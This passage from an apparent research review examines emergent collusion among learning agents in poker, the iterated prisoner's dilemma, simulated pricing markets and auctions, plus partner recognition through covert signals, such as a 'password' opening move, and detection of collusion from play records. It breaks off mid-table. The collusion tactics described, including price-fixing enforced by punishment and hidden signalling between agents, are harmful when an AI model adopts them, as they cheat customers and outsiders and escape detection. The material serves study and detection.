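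In *Team of Rivals*, Shapira, Rom and colleagues (2026) built a single poker player, Havoc, from a team of networks. They trained eight networks to imitate eight human professionals, using hands from the Pluribus experiment. Another network, the master, chooses which of the eight will make the next decision, and its reward is the money Havoc wins or loses. Havoc does not recognise its opponents, and the researchers changed its seat at random.

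Shapira and colleagues measured only average earnings per game and did not test whether any two seats were cooperating. In 4,000 six-player games against an imitation of Pluribus and four of the eight networks playing on their own, Havoc earned 0.013 in the study's units, more than any other player. Player 7, one of the eight networks, earned 0.012 in these games, up from 0.003 in a series without Havoc. Havoc relied on player 7 for 77 per cent of its decisions when one opponent was left, but player 5, which Havoc used far less, improved by more, from −0.017 to −0.005, so the gains do not clearly point to cooperation between Havoc and player 7. Shapira and colleagues attribute such changes to the complexity of games with many players and leave them for later work.

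### Why alliances may not form

Researchers have not varied the possible causes one at a time in a card game, so how much each matters in poker is partly guesswork. The best-supported explanation is that agents have no way to enforce a deal. When Ben raises with a seven and a two so that Anna can win the pot, the rules don't require her to return the favor. In Gifting, learners that had failed succeeded once they could sign binding contracts, although each was still rewarded only for its own result.

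A player might return a favour in a later hand, but most poker programs treat each hand as a separate game. Pluribus began every hand in its tests with the same number of chips, and its strategy did not change with its opponents' earlier play. Memory can make a difference in repeated games. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that two simple learners can come to cooperate even when both begin by always defecting. Memory isn't always enough, though. The agents in Gifting could remember the current game and had five turns each in which to return a favour, but they still threw their chips away.

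Changing seats makes it harder to favour a particular player. An agent that always sat to Ben's right could learn to help the player on its left, but with random seating the same habit would help every player equally often. The agents in Gifting changed seats at random in every game, yet they still formed alliances in the experiments with contracts. Random seating therefore doesn't prevent an alliance when agents have another way to find a partner.

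Many self-play programs also use the same network in every seat. This doesn't give the copies a common interest, because training still rewards each decision according to the winnings of the player who made it. If one player's raise helps another player win, the raise gets no credit for that gain.

The three learners in Gifting were trained independently and also failed to cooperate, so shared weights can't fully explain the missing alliances. In some games a shared network could help, because all copies would interpret a bet the same way. But it would also treat a partner and a victim the same way unless something in the game distinguished them, so it may matter whether agents can recognise their partner.

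## Collusion between learning agents in repeated games and simulated markets

Self-interested learners have colluded in settings simpler than a card game. In these settings, the same agents meet repeatedly and can react to what happened last time. The clearest cases come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma and from simulated markets, where the agents are sellers and customers pay higher prices when they collude.

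### How two defectors learn to cooperate

Bertrand, Duque, Calvano and Gidel prove in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two simple learners can move from always defecting to a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round, and defects if their choices differed.

Suppose Anna and Ben each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both use win-stay, lose-shift, and Anna defects once. She gets 4 instead of 3, but their choices now differ, so both defect in the next round and she gets 1 instead of 3. Then they go back to cooperating. Anna has gained 1 and lost 2 a round later. If she values a reward in the next round at a fraction γ of the same reward now, defecting doesn't pay as long as 2γ is greater than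 1. With *T*, *R* and *P* as in the alliance dilemmas, the general condition is

γ > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*).

The agents must also experiment only rarely. In the prisoner's dilemma that Carl pays for, where a lone defector gets 5, the right-hand side is 1, so no γ below 1 is large enough.

The agents learn by Q-learning, which uses a table of estimated long-run values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each choice *a* in each situation *s*. Here the situation is the pair of choices from the last round, so the table has four situations, two choices and eight values. An agent normally makes the choice with the higher value. When it receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s*′, it changes one entry:

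*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where the maximum runs over the choices *a*′ available next and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Anna and Ben both act on the same table.

Everything depends on the starting values. They must make both agents defect in every situation, but they must also be optimistic, meaning higher than a lifetime of mutual defection would justify. Write *Q*(DD, C) for the value of cooperating after both defected, and *Q*(CC, C) for the value of cooperating after both cooperated. The theorem requires

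*P*/(1 − γ) < *Q*(DD, C) < *R*/(1 − γ) − (*R* − *P*)/(1 − γ²) < *Q*(CC, C) < *R*/(1 − γ),

and the value of defecting after mutual defection must start below *Q*(CC, C). With γ = 0.6 and the payoffs above, one possible set of starting values is:

| Last round | Choice now | Starting value | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | Defect | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Both defected | Cooperate | 4 | 2.5 to 4.375 |
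| Both cooperated | Defect | 7 | Above 6 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 6 | 4.375 to 7.5 |

Suppose the agents never experiment and α is 0.1. They begin by defecting, and each round of mutual defection lowers the value of defecting from 5 towards 2.5, the value of permanent mutual defection. After 13 rounds it falls below 4, and both agents try cooperating. But they still defect after mutual cooperation, because defecting then has a value of 7, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation towards 4.375. It drops below 6 after four such defections, and both agents cooperate in every round from the 22nd on.

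The agents would never have tried cooperating if *Q*(DD, C) had started below 2.5, and they would have gone on alternating if *Q*(CC, C) had started below 4.375.

Anna and Ben make the same choice in every round of this example because they use the same table, see the same history and never act at random. Neither ever receives the 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, or the 0 for cooperating while the other defects. They are in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, without the temptation to defect alone that defines a prisoner's dilemma. They don't learn the punishment either, because the table starts with defection as the choice after a round with different choices, and no such round ever occurs to change it.

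A second theorem covers agents that explore, taking the choice they value less with a small probability ε. If ε and the learning rate α are small enough, the agents reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating pattern with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This takes time proportional to 1/α. Bertrand and colleagues checked this with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was more likely when both were small and never appeared at ε = 0.2.

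They also replaced the table with a small neural network, whose starting values a programmer can't set directly. They first trained the network for 500 rounds against an opponent that chose at random. This taught it to defect but also made its starting values optimistic, since a random opponent cooperates half the time. The network then trained against itself while ε fell from 1/2 to 0.01. The agents learned to cooperate in one situation after another, even after rounds in which their choices had differed. Around iteration 6,000, these agents did learn to punish by defecting after such rounds, which completed win-stay, lose-shift.

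The proofs assume that both agents share a Q-table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations without this assumption in which the agents switch between strategies but still cooperate most of the time.

### Sellers that learn to charge more

Much of the research on pricing follows an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learners sell competing products. In each period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices, knowing only the previous period's prices, and earns its own profit. A formula calculates sales from the prices. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues report that sellers still did this with unequal costs or demand, different numbers of sellers and various kinds of uncertainty.

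Learning took about a million periods, or more than a century at one price change an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), a newer method, soft actor-critic, needed about 50,000 periods in the same market, or almost six years of hourly prices. Soft actor-critic adjusts neural networks instead of single table entries, so one observation also changes its estimates for similar prices.

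Frick measures collusion by the profit gain, (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit if they acted as one monopolist. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30 per cent and ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. The average is limited evidence of collusion because it is below Frick's 40 per cent benchmark for uniform pricing, which presumably means sellers that pick prices at random.

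The responses to price cuts are better evidence of collusion. Frick stopped the trained sellers from learning further, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and compared its profits with what it would have earned otherwise. In 36 per cent of these tests, the cut didn't raise its profits. In those cases the rival cut its own price for a period, and then both sellers raised their prices together, step by step. When the cut did raise profits, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent or less.

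High prices combined with punishment point to collusion, but passing this test alone doesn't prove it. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 per cent of the price cuts were unprofitable, as one would expect when sellers already charge about that price.

With three sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 25 per cent, and the share of runs that passed the test fell to 30 per cent. With four sellers, punishments took about 100,000 periods to become effective.

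Collusion can also emerge in finite games. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) used a market modelled on airline tickets, with limited stock and a fixed end. Two kinds of deep learning agents consistently learned to collude and quickly returned to high prices after a forced price cut.

Frick also cites a study in which German petrol stations' margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one station had it. It is not known whether that software learned by trial and error, as the simulated sellers did.

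### Markets where agents did not collude

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, simulated firms that bid for public contracts. Each firm offers either a fair price or a higher, collusive one. If all offer the collusive price, they share a larger profit, but if any offer the fair price, those firms share the contract and the rest get nothing. When the firms are equal, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the percentage of auctions during training in which every firm chose the collusive price.

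| Learning method | 2 equal firms | 2 unequal firms | 5 equal firms | 5 unequal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MAPPO | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| D3QN (deep Q-learning) | 16 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| UCB | 58 | 55 | 43 | 8 |

The 16 per cent for deep Q-learning could be explained without coordination. If two firms each chose the collusive price 40 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would choose it in 16 per cent of auctions and they would differ in 48 per cent, close to the 47 per cent observed.

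UCB is the exception, and it has no memory of its rivals' actions, so it can't punish them. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has tried less often, then picks the highest total without randomness. Identical firms with identical results therefore make identical choices, and Sadoune and colleagues attribute the collusion to this self-reinforcing pattern. The same effect appears in the first theorem of Bertrand and colleagues. The two firms chose differently in only 2 per cent of auctions, so they learned that high prices were profitable but rarely found out what undercutting would earn. With five unequal firms, whose results differ, the effect mostly disappears.

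In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) studied market makers, traders who offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Alone in the market, agent A earned an average of 506 and agent B1 earned 437. When they shared the market, A earned 193 and B1 earned 275, less in total than A earned alone. Wang and colleagues found "no evidence of collusion" and suggest this is because a random process outside the agents' control moved the asset's price.

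The way the agents were trained is another possible explanation. Each agent saw only the asset's price, the time, and its own cash and inventory, not the other's offers. A had finished training before B1 began, so A could not learn to reward or punish B1, although B1 could adapt to A. Agents that can't respond to each other are unlikely to develop the kind of collusion that Frick found.

Wang and colleagues also put two copies of B1 in the market. Together they earned 442, about the same as one copy alone, and the gap between buying and selling prices barely changed. The copies were just repeating what they had learned against A, though in a real market, prices that don't fall when a competitor arrives would look suspicious.

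*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes several other market-making experiments that produced collusion. In one, collusion depended strongly on how finely the agents could adjust their prices.

### Strategy or unfinished learning

High prices can also come from agents that haven't learned enough. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If a seller earned little from a low price during a price war and then moved to a high price, its estimate for the low price may be badly out of date. Unless it tries that price again, it won't discover that undercutting has become profitable. Its high price is then a mistake that happens to benefit its rival, much like accidental collusion in poker.

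Asker, Fershtman and Pakes made this objection by changing how the sellers learn. As Frick describes their version, a seller uses some knowledge of economics to estimate what every other price would have earned, and updates all of its values in each period. It learns much faster, and prices typically settle at the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) adds that even minimal economic knowledge, such as knowing that higher prices reduce demand, substantially lowers collusion.

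Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the important difference is how the agents explore. The learners that Asker and his co-authors criticised explored mechanically, whereas those in the earlier studies tried prices at random. Calvano and colleagues argue that learners that update one value at a time do acquire truly collusive strategies when they explore at random.

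Frick's results suggest that both sides are partly right. In some runs the sellers punished price cuts strongly enough to make them unprofitable, but in most they did not. Sellers using another learning method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, but they did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), recent work stresses the distinction between high prices and collusion. The paper still uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, and it cites the argument that high prices harm customers however the sellers arrived at them.

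The objection matters for poker because an agent trained with counterfactual regret minimization, like the sellers in Asker et al.'s version, learns from every possible action, not only the one it took. Such an agent is therefore less likely than a Q-learner to keep colluding because no agent has tried the alternative. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that sellers widely do.

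### When sellers can't see what their rivals did

Punishment is harder if nobody can be sure who deserves it. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested this with two Q-learners that choose how much to produce. The market price is

*p* = *d* − (*q*₁ + *q*₂),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their outputs and *d*, the strength of demand, is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Neither firm observes *d* or the other's output, and each bases its next decision only on the last price. In competition each would produce 100 and earn 10,000 on average. By restricting output to 75 they could earn 11,250 each.

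If both firms keep to 75 and demand is weak, the price is 290 − 150 = 140. If demand is strong but one firm secretly produces 95, the price is 310 − 170, which is also 140. The firm that kept to 75 can't tell whether demand was weak or the other firm overproduced. Producing the extra 20 gains the other firm about 1,100 on average. About 30 per cent of possible prices are ambiguous in this way to a firm that knows its own output.

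The algorithms still learned to collude, earning profits well above the competitive level but below those of full collusion. A low price, whether caused by betrayal or weak demand, set off a price war that was severe at first and then faded. Profits fell as prices became less informative. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), a later study of simulated electricity auctions, found that agents also kept prices high without seeing everything their rivals did, particularly when network capacity limited supply. It presents this finding as a warning that calls for more research, not as conclusive evidence.

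In these markets, the hidden information is mostly rivals' past actions. Poker players also have private information about their own position, which can damage cooperation more. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), two Q-learners kept colluding when both could see changes in demand. They lowered prices when demand was strong, because undercutting is most profitable then. When only one could see demand, the other responded to these cuts as defections, and the resulting price wars kept prices low throughout.

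Auctions are closer to card games, and their rules can affect whether agents collude. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* describes experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learners colluded when the winner paid its own bid, but bid competitively when the winner paid the second-highest bid. It is unclear whether this would still hold if each bidder had a private valuation of the item, since a low bid could then be either a favour to another bidder or an honest reflection of a low valuation.

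### What a poker table has in common with these markets

| Condition | Simulated markets | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| The same partners meet again | In every period | In a cash game, as long as nobody leaves |
| Memory of past rounds | One period is often enough | People have it, but many programs start every hand afresh |
| Visible defection | The rival's price, or a market price that hints at it | Bets are visible, folded cards are not |
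| A third party who can't respond | Customers follow a fixed formula | Carl can play differently or leave |

Colluding poker players can sometimes detect defection without seeing each other's cards. If Anna and Ben have settled into raising after each other's raises, whatever they hold, Anna knows at once when Ben doesn't. But Carl, their opponent, sees the same bets and may notice the pattern. If Ben helped only when his cards were bad, the collusion would be harder for Carl to notice but also harder for Anna to check, because Ben could fold and let her assume he had a reason.

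*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that collusion was more likely when sellers could detect and react to a rival's current price, and that random delays between price changes could reduce it. Poker favours collusion in this respect, because players take turns and see each bet as it happens.

Repetition helps sustain collusion only if the partners return each other's favours. Mazrooei's colluders with λ = 0.9 did equally well on average across all seating orders. But if one colluder, Anna, stays on the left of the other, Ben, while the deal moves round the table, the same results imply that she does about 78 mbb/g worse than without collusion and he does about 137 mbb/g better. A self-interested Anna would stop helping Ben unless they changed seats or he repaid her some other way.

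The largest difference is that in three-player poker, two agents have to pair up against a third, Carl, who is as capable as they are. In most of these markets, every seller gains when prices rise, so no seller has to choose a partner, and the customers never learn. Carl can respond to frequent raises by playing fewer hands, or by calling more often once he suspects that the raises don't indicate strong hands. He can also offer Anna a better deal than Ben does, since she gains just as much from an alliance with either of them.

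## Whether agents must recognise their partner

Anna can side with Ben against Carl only if she can tell which opponent is Ben. Her designer may tell her, she may have to work it out from how the others play, or she may have no way of knowing.

| What an agent knows | Cooperation this permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its designer tells it who its partner is | A joint plan from the first move, with sacrifices and agreed signals | Partners in bridge, the Peasants in DouDizhu |
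| It can find out from play | Cooperation after a period of testing, which may cost something or go wrong | Players with hidden identities who meet for several rounds |
| It can't find out | Only habits that treat everyone in the same position alike | Copies of Pluribus, which do not know who they are playing |

Agents that know who their partner is can also choose when to collude. For example, the agents built by Mazrooei and colleagues played normally unless their partner was at the table.

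### Finding a teammate by its moves

*Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (Goodman, 2018) trains agents for a tournament that hides every player's identity. Each player meets every other player once, in random order, for several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player sees its current opponent's earlier moves but can't watch other matches or send messages. At the end, the player with the highest score collects everyone's points and the rest get nothing.

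Two of the players are Q-learners that form a team and split any prize equally, so this is rewarded collusion. The other five follow fixed rules. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one copies its opponent's last move (tit-for-tat). Another defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, and the last cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects from then on. Goodman deducted 3 points per opponent from the learners because they could otherwise win by defecting in the last round, without colluding.

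In every winning team, one agent became what Goodman calls the master and the other the servant. When they met, the master defected in the first round and cooperated in the second. From then on, the master defected and the servant cooperated. If the servant cooperates throughout a six-round match, the master scores 28 and the servant 3, whereas each would have scored 18 if both had always cooperated. The team gives up 5 points in total so that one agent can win the tournament.

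Defecting once and then cooperating works as a password because none of the five fixed players does this against an opponent that cooperates. Four of them open by cooperating and the other always defects. But recognition doesn't have to be mutual. In Goodman's example, the master checks only whether its opponent has retaliated, so it treats the servant exactly as it treats the player that tolerates a single defection. The servant has to distinguish between opponents more carefully, because giving points to the wrong one could lose the team the prize.

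The agents reliably learned to win when matches lasted more than five rounds. Goodman then put together agents from 20 independent training runs, without further training. In 85 per cent of cases, at least one combination of a master and a servant won the tournament, and in 58 per cent of those cases both combinations did. (It is not clear whether a case here means a single run or a pair of runs.)

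Agents that had never met could therefore often recognise each other. Goodman attributes this to the fixed opponents, which left little freedom in choosing a signal because the wrong opening move against one of them would hurt the team later. But these opponents never learn, so none of them could discover the signal. A learning opponent could collect the servant's points for itself by defecting once, cooperating once and then defecting every time.

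### Why strangers often fail to cooperate

Agents trained together usually develop much more arbitrary habits. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left".

Such a convention can start by accident. Suppose that early in training, Ben plays his leftmost card slightly more often after a blue hint. Anna then does better if she gives that hint when his leftmost card is playable. This gives Ben more reason to play that card after a blue hint. After many games, the meaning of the hint is fixed. In another training run, the same process may give "blue" a different meaning.

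Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on the partner they trained with. They repeated the same two-player training several times with different random starting points. They then paired every first player with every second player and recorded the average combined score of each pair over 100 games. The measure, called joint-policy correlation, is the proportional loss

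*R* = (*D* − *O*)/*D*,

where *D* is the average score of agents that trained together and *O* the average for agents from different runs.

| Game | Trained together | Different runs | Loss | Loss after training with varied opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
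| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% | None |

(For the middle map, the published averages imply losses of about 61 and 13 per cent, so some of the figures must be wrong, but the pattern is the same.)

In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The player who is hit returns to a starting position but loses no points. Each agent was rewarded only for its own points, yet pairs that had trained together scored far more in total than pairs that had not. They may have learned where to expect each other. Self-interested agents can therefore come to depend on a particular partner's habits, but this game had only two players, so there was no one to collude against.

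The loss from mixing agents trained in different runs was greater on larger maps, where agents saw less of what was happening. But hidden information doesn't always make agents dependent on their training partners. When MacQueen and Wright mixed players from different runs of three-player Leduc poker, where cards are hidden, the players lost very little. Lanctot and colleagues found almost no loss when agents gathered apples or found a path, presumably because those tasks needed little coordination.

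Their formula can't be applied directly to collusion in poker because all the players' winnings always add up to zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Researchers would have to look only at what two of the players win together from the same outsider.

### Training without private conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to prevent arbitrary conventions. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from different runs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do better with the tenth lever, because its value is the only thing that distinguishes any lever from the rest.

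Other-play finds this solution by randomly relabelling the game for one partner during training. If π₁ and π₂ are the partners' policies, φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and *J* is the average score, training maximises

E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

averaged over all such relabellings. A partner that always pulls the third lever now turns up at any of the nine equally often, so only the tenth is reliable.

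The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. The game's maximum score is 25.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
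| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other training runs of the same design, so agents can coordinate across runs and still be hard for people to play with.

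Other-play doesn't remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with other-play tend to hint a card's number to show that it is playable.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that other-play may have several equally good solutions that don't work together. This might explain why strangers still scored more than 8 points below training partners in the second row. Treutlein and colleagues solve the problem by giving all agents the same rule for breaking ties, but they acknowledge that such a rule is itself an arbitrary agreement.

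In hold'em, the suits are interchangeable, so other-play could stop partners from using them as a code. But a raise and a fold have different consequences, so no relabelling can swap them, and a strategy of raising whenever a partner raises would survive the training. This argument rests only on how the method works, since nobody seems to have tested other-play against collusion.

Other researchers let agents learn a stranger's habits during play. This is part of ad hoc teamwork, which *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes as working with previously unknown teammates. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), an agent infers its partner's intentions and picks the most suitable of several trained responses. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to three and five players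 in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents had to coordinate with their own team and with unfamiliar collaborators at the same time.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train an agent with partners that differ in how many conventions they can follow. The agent has to probe what its partner can do, then steer it towards the best convention they both know. The agent outperformed those trained with earlier methods when partners could follow more than one convention.

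In all of these experiments, the partners want the same outcome. The methods could help two agents that already have a reason to collude, even if they had never trained together. The same methods could equally help Carl work out what the pair's bets mean.

### Bids that describe hidden cards

Bridge shows how legal moves come to carry information when agents know their partner. Four players hold 13 cards each and play in two teams, with partners sitting opposite each other. Before playing the cards, they bid for a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of rounds (tricks), usually with a named suit as trumps. A bid can also give the bidder's partner information about the bidder's cards.

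In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained two partners to bid while their opponents always passed. One neural network uses the bids so far to estimate which cards the partner holds. Another chooses a bid using this estimate and the agent's own cards. Training alternates between the two networks, which both partners share.

Besides the score from the game, an agent gets a reward for bids that help its partner guess its cards. The total is

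*r* = *r*ₑ + α*r*꜀,

where *r*ₑ is the score, *r*꜀ is how far the bid reduces the error of the partner's best estimate so far, and α sets the weight of this extra reward. The weight starts at 5 and falls during training.

The table compares the bidder's cards with what the partner believed after the opening bid, averaged over test deals. Cards are measured in high card points, with 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An average hand has 10 points, or 2.5 in each suit.

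| Opening bid | Points in named suit | Partner's estimate | Total points | Partner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 1 diamond | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 1 heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

The partner's estimates are right on average, though individual guesses may be well off. Nobody programmed the meanings of the bids, but they are not arbitrary, because a bid can become the final contract and naming a strong suit is safer. So an unfamiliar partner could probably understand them too.

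Agents without the extra reward also learned to bid well, but improved more slowly late in training. A shared score was thus enough for some signalling to develop. The opponents always passed, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have gained by interpreting the bids.

### When both partners have to change

Partners can also get stuck with a poor convention. Suppose Anna sees a number from 1 to 4, and Ben must guess it from two signals she sends him, each 0 or 1. They have agreed on signals for 1, 2 and 3, but when the number is 4, Anna sends 00, which Ben reads as 1. Neither of them uses 11. They can improve only if both start using 11 for 4 at once, because Ben won't understand it if only Anna changes, and Anna will never send it if only Ben changes.

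Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, developed a method that looks for such joint changes. It calculates their combined effect as

Δ*v* = Σ π′(*h*) [Σ σ′(*a*)*v*(*ha*) − *v*(*h*)].

The outer sum runs over the positions *h* where a partner's strategy changes, and the inner sum runs over the actions *a* available there. The new strategy chooses *a* with probability σ′(*a*), and *ha* is the position after that action. The old strategies determine the values *v*, while π′(*h*) is the chance of reaching *h* under the new ones.

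In the example, Anna's change alone is worth nothing. If Ben also learns the new meaning of 11, he guesses right instead of wrong a quarter of the time, so the joint change is worth 1/4. But CFR weights Ben's regret by how often Anna currently sends 11. She never sends it, so he has no incentive to learn the new meaning.

In versions of this game with 8 to 128 numbers, CFR strategies earned average scores of 0.85 to 0.89 out of a possible 1. Joint policy search raised the average to 1.00 in every version.

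The researchers then applied a sampling version of the method to a bridge program trained by self-play. The search considered one player's bid, the opponent's reply and the partner's next bid. After this training, the program beat WBridge5, a former world champion among bridge programs, by 0.63 international match points per board over 1,000 boards, with a standard error of 0.22. A margin of 0.1 is considered meaningful in computer bridge.

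This comparison somewhat favours the new program. The researchers replaced the card play with a calculation that assumes everyone can see all the cards, and WBridge5 was not built for that. WBridge5 also follows human conventions, so it may have misread its opponents' bids.

Tests against ten independently trained programs better isolate the benefit of joint changes. The average margin was 0.27 with further ordinary training, 0.37 with a search for changes by one partner, and 0.66 with a search for changes by both, with uncertainties of 0.11 to 0.13. The 0.66 came from the best of three settings for how often to search. The other two gave 0.47 and 0.39, so the benefit depends on this setting. Each team consisted of two copies of the same program, so the tests don't show whether partners from different runs could coordinate.

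### Three copies at a poker table

Bridge partners share a score and recognise each other by where they sit. Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Carl are copies of one poker agent, each rewarded for its own winnings. Each knows its own cards, its position and the bets so far in the hand. If Anna's raise means that she has a weak hand, Ben and Carl can both work this out because they interpret bets in the same way, so she can't tell Ben without also telling Carl. She can favour one copy over the other only if they differ in seat, identity or history.

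A shared convention could still disadvantage an outsider who misreads bets that the copies understand. The large losses between strangers in Hanabi show that such misunderstandings can matter, but the small losses in Leduc suggest they matter less in poker.

Seat position alone is a poor basis for collusion. Suppose three copies of an agent play together, and each does the player on its left a favour that costs it 10 chips, brings that player 15 and takes 5 from the third. Everyone breaks even. If an outsider who accepts favours but does none replaces one copy, the outsider gains 10 chips and the two remaining copies lose 10 between them.

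| Event | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna helps Ben | −10 | +15 | −5 |
| Ben helps Carl | −5 | −10 | +15 |
| Total | −15 | +5 | +10 |

The two copies lose 10 chips to Carl because their habit helps whoever sits on the left. Agents collude better when each seat has its own strategy, trained for a particular partner, as with the agents that Mazrooei and colleagues rewarded for colluding.

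If the program shows each player's name, an agent can learn to treat two opponents differently. But a name alone gives a self-interested agent no reason to prefer one of them. Bridge, DouDizhu and the colluding agents of Mazrooei and colleagues show what partners who know each other can do when they share a reward, but not whether self-interested poker agents would use names to form a partnership.

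Agents can also use the history of play to tell opponents apart. In the Gifting game of Hughes and colleagues, a contract signed during play was enough for agents to tell partner from victim. Poker agents would have to rely on their memory of each other's bets.

Recognising a copy from ordinary bets could take a long time. Suppose copies raise 30 per cent of the time in a certain situation and outsiders raise 20 per cent of the time. If an opponent were equally likely at first to be either, it would typically take about 106 observed decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is a copy. A deliberate signal like the one in Goodman's tournament could be faster, but sending it might lose the agent chips, and an observant outsider could imitate it. An agent that keeps no memory between hands, like Pluribus, could not build up this evidence.

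Without experiments on self-interested poker agents, whether recognition would be enough for collusion to emerge is still a matter of argument.

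## Detecting collusion from the record of play

Carl sees every bet, but not the cards that Anna and Ben fold. An online poker site, or a researcher running a simulated game, has a record of all the cards and bets, and can use it to estimate how much each action helped or harmed each player. Mazrooei and colleagues based their detection method on this idea. The method assumes only that colluders act to increase their joint winnings, so it doesn't require a description of what collusion looks like.

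### Putting a price on each action

The method uses a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand, given all the cards and bets so far. Mazrooei and colleagues obtain these estimates by assuming that everyone plays the rest of the hand with the same fixed strategy. At the end of the hand, a player's value is what that player won or lost.

Player *k*'s effect on player *j* over a hand is

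*C*(*j*, *k*) = Σ [*V*ⱼ(*ha*) − *V*ⱼ(*h*)],

where *V*ⱼ is player *j*'s value. The sum runs over the points *h* at which *k* acted, *a* is the action *k* chose and *ha* is the situation right after it. The same calculation for the deal of the cards measures luck.

Suppose the value function gives Anna +18 chips, Ben −10 and Carl −8 just before Ben's raise with a seven and a two. Just after the raise, the values are +58, −38 and −20, because Carl will now almost certainly fold. The raise has therefore helped Anna by 40 chips and hurt Ben by 28 and Carl by 12.

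A collusion table collects these effects for one hand or averages them over many. This is the example in the 2013 paper, for players A, B and C:

| | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
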